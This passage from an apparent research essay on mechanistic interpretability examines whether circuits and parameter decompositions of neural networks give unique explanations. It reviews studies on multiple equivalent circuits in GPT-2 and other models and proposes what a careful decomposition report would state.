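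The edit didn't require a decomposition either. As a baseline, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank matrices added to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, the adapters achieved a better trade-off between the intended change and its side effects than the manual edit did. With 10 examples, they did better than the manual edit on the tokens around emoticons but worse on the rest of the data. The researchers chose the task because a few subcomponents seemed devoted to it, so the experiment doesn't show how often such edits would work.

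### Many circuits for one behaviour

Most of the evidence that several explanations can fit one network comes from circuit analysis, which doesn't split weights. A circuit is a subset of the network's existing units, such as neurons, attention heads or the connections between them, that can reproduce one behaviour when researchers remove or overwrite the rest.

In the small "exclusive or" network described earlier, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that compute the function perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid logic-gate interpretations, giving about 45,500 explanations in all. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 ways to fit the algorithms to the network, with at least one for each algorithm.

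As the two hidden layers widened from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports more equivalent circuits in wider networks, and only a weak link between uniqueness and training methods that encourage sparsity.

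We can't enumerate every circuit in a language model, but a search can still find different circuits that do the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found one circuit, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500 and share only 96, while random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Each circuit, running alone, chose the right name every time. They later found 20 such circuits, and one with only three connections. None of those three connections was indispensable, because the search still found good circuits without it.

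Chen and colleagues argue that these are all genuine mechanisms of the normal network, unlike backup components that take over only after damage. This is open to doubt, because removing the smaller circuit lowers accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though 1,193 of the larger circuit's connections remain. Either the larger circuit depends on the 96 connections it shares with the smaller one, or the rest of the network interferes with it. Choosing which of 32,500 connections to keep is also a kind of training, which might assemble a solution that the full network doesn't use. Bushnaq and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier methods that learn which units to mask. They expect partial ablation of the masked units to break many of the resulting circuits.

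*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) avoided the search problem by testing every subset of a small group of neurons. The questions had two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character often made the model answer with the intermediate step instead. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For some of the questions where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

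Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 when it was higher), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. A small effect is enough to change a low-confidence answer, and many different sets of neurons can produce one. Part of this non-uniqueness therefore comes from using a changed answer as the test.

### Different circuits, same computation?

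Two circuits can have different connections and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the copied tokens were and ran each extraction three times. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections specific to one frequency range also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

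The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. In those six, the circuits differed in both structure and function. The negative result for copying is therefore informative, although it doesn't cover differences between token positions or between features within a component.

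*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found that an analyst's choices can change the explanation of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. The study varied seven of these choices, including how to ablate units and how to score a circuit, using only options from published software. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement for the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73% of pairs of these combinations gave different statements. About 48% of the statements attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late layers. When circuit size was held fixed and left out of the statement, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits.

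Mahale rejects the idea that these circuits are one mechanism in different forms, because their behaviour agreed hardly better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015). This conflicts less than it seems to with the work of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept the method fixed and varied the inputs, whereas Mahale varied the standard for a good circuit. Slightly more than half of Mahale's surviving circuits met a standard called comprehensiveness, which measures the damage done by removing a circuit and doesn't require the circuit to work alone. Circuits that meet different standards can explain different things about a model, so they aren't necessarily rival explanations.

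Circuits can also vary for reasons other than non-uniqueness. If the model handles two examples differently, their circuits should differ, and both can be right. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the exact causal effect of a single connection varies widely between inputs from the same task, and that fast approximations add noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the variation between samples with a better estimator, but found that prompts with different wording tend to activate different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) therefore groups examples with similar computations before looking for a circuit in each group.

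### From circuits to weights

None of these counts applies to parameter decomposition. A circuit covers one behaviour and can ignore most of the network, while the parts of a decomposition must add up to all the weights and account for every input in the dataset. Two circuits that barely overlap could be different selections of parts from the same decomposition.

The tests from these papers carry over to parameter decomposition better than their numerical results do. Following Chen and colleagues, one could train a second decomposition with a penalty for resembling the first and see how different it becomes before its loss rises. Such a penalty searches for solutions that training with different random seeds would usually miss. Following Bayat Makou and colleagues, one could match groups of parts between two runs and compare the effects of ablating them on many kinds of text. If the effects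 agree where the individual vectors don't, the difference between the runs is probably harmless.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a label can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero lowered a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the first 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer relied on, with no sign of information about the particular city. A part of a parameter decomposition that is always needed could get a misleading label in the same way.

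### Is uniqueness worth demanding?

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many equally faithful decompositions exist, and they rank mechanistic faithfulness above agreement across seeds. Their reason is that neural networks may learn so well because good solutions are plentiful. The ranking makes sense, because two runs that agree on an unfaithful decomposition are both wrong. But knowing that a decomposition is faithful isn't enough to identify which statements about its single parts are arbitrary. Faithfulness also ensures that parts combine properly only if they come from the same decomposition. If one team contributes the part that reads t and another contributes the part that reads t − s from a different decomposition, their sum is the matrix with rows (7.5, −2.5) and (−2.5, 2.5), not 5I. VPD's low agreement across seeds may also reflect errors rather than many good decompositions.

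Uniqueness matters little on the pragmatic view, which asks only for prediction and control, but it becomes important if an explanation must also provide understanding. Méloux and colleagues compare the pragmatic case to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison holds for a fixed change to the weights, since every exact decomposition describes the same edited network. It fails when someone specifies the change by a label, because "remove the part that detects tests" means different edits under different decompositions, and some decompositions have no such part. So control also requires some uniqueness, at least of the part to be removed.

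One way to get a unique explanation is to tighten the criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of a network's internal states, with a justification for anything left out. They doubt that simplicity alone is enough, and in their experiments it didn't single out one explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to separate findings about whether a component affects the behaviour, what operation it performs, and how it depends on other components. The next step they propose is to look for what stays the same across conditions such as random seeds, changing the level of description if necessary.

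Tighter criteria can produce a unique answer that is wrong, as the SVD does when the network's own directions aren't perpendicular. A new criterion therefore needs justification beyond uniqueness, such as better predictions about ablations not used in training. Looking for what stays the same across decompositions can instead produce claims that are correct but uninformative, because coarser descriptions are more stable. For example, the sum of all the parts is identical in every exact decomposition, but it is just the original weight matrix.

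Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee of stability. Their method runs a circuit search on many random subsets of the data and counts how often each unit appears in the result. It certifies a unit as inside or outside the circuit if the runs agree often enough, and otherwise leaves it undecided. If τ is the required level of agreement and p the probability of deleting each example, the certified decisions stay the same under any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

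r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. In language models, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections at the same or higher accuracy.

The guarantee covers changes to the data but not other explanations of the same data. If several circuits score equally well and the search always returns the same one, that circuit can be certified even though the search never finds the others. Harshman raised the same objection to simple structure. For parameter decomposition, such a guarantee would also require many full training runs.

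One can treat all equivalent explanations as a single answer instead of choosing among them. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two models, they create variants of each by altering components that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether a model's internal activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. In 600 small transformers that used six known algorithms to detect permutations, equivalence scores averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms based on sorting and 0.01 between those and the two based on counting. On the task of choosing between two names, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families.

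To create the variants, however, researchers must already know which components the behaviour doesn't depend on. If several circuits fit, the result may depend on which one they use. For parameter decomposition, equivalence classes are better justified where the theory specifies the remaining freedom, as it does for a block in a linear layer. All the ways of dividing the block then form one class, which the block's sum and span describe completely. The low agreement between VPD runs doesn't show that the runs differ only in how they divide such blocks.

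### What a careful report of a decomposition would state

A reader needs to know the assumptions behind a decomposition: the dataset, the weights in the loss, the cutoff for importance, the number of available subcomponents and the strength of the adversary. A report that counts components should also give α. Mahale's results suggest varying these choices as well as listing them, because standardizing the most influential one, the way of scoring a circuit, still left 59% of pairs in disagreement.

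To show how much freedom remains in the decomposition, the report should list groups of parts that are always needed together. Only the sum and span of such a group have meaning. The report should also list pairs in which one part is needed whenever the other is. For all other parts, it can give the amount the vectors can change before the loss rises by more than the usual difference between runs.

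A report of agreement across seeds should give the whole distribution of similarities instead of an average, with a suitable random baseline. The three verdicts of Anani and colleagues would work well here, marking each part as recurring, not recurring or undecided. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* recommends resampling the data and reporting stability routinely, which would separate the effect of the dataset from that of the seed.

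**Conclusions that hold across alternatives.** For each main claim, the report should give the number of alternative decompositions in which it holds. Mahale proposes filing a statement with a regulator only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses produce it. In the study, the most common statement reached 41%, short of even the most lenient threshold, 80%. Claims about what a group of parts does also need the controls Yavuz recommends: activations taken from other inputs, the sizes of the sufficient subsets, and the model's confidence before the intervention.

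A single valid decomposition that contains a mechanism refutes the claim that the mechanism is absent, even if most valid decompositions lack it. A careful researcher would report that the layer that receives t and s passes on a test signal and a formality signal, that removing the whole block erases both, and that the data don't determine how to divide the block. The researcher would neither name a test-detecting part nor claim that the model lacks one.
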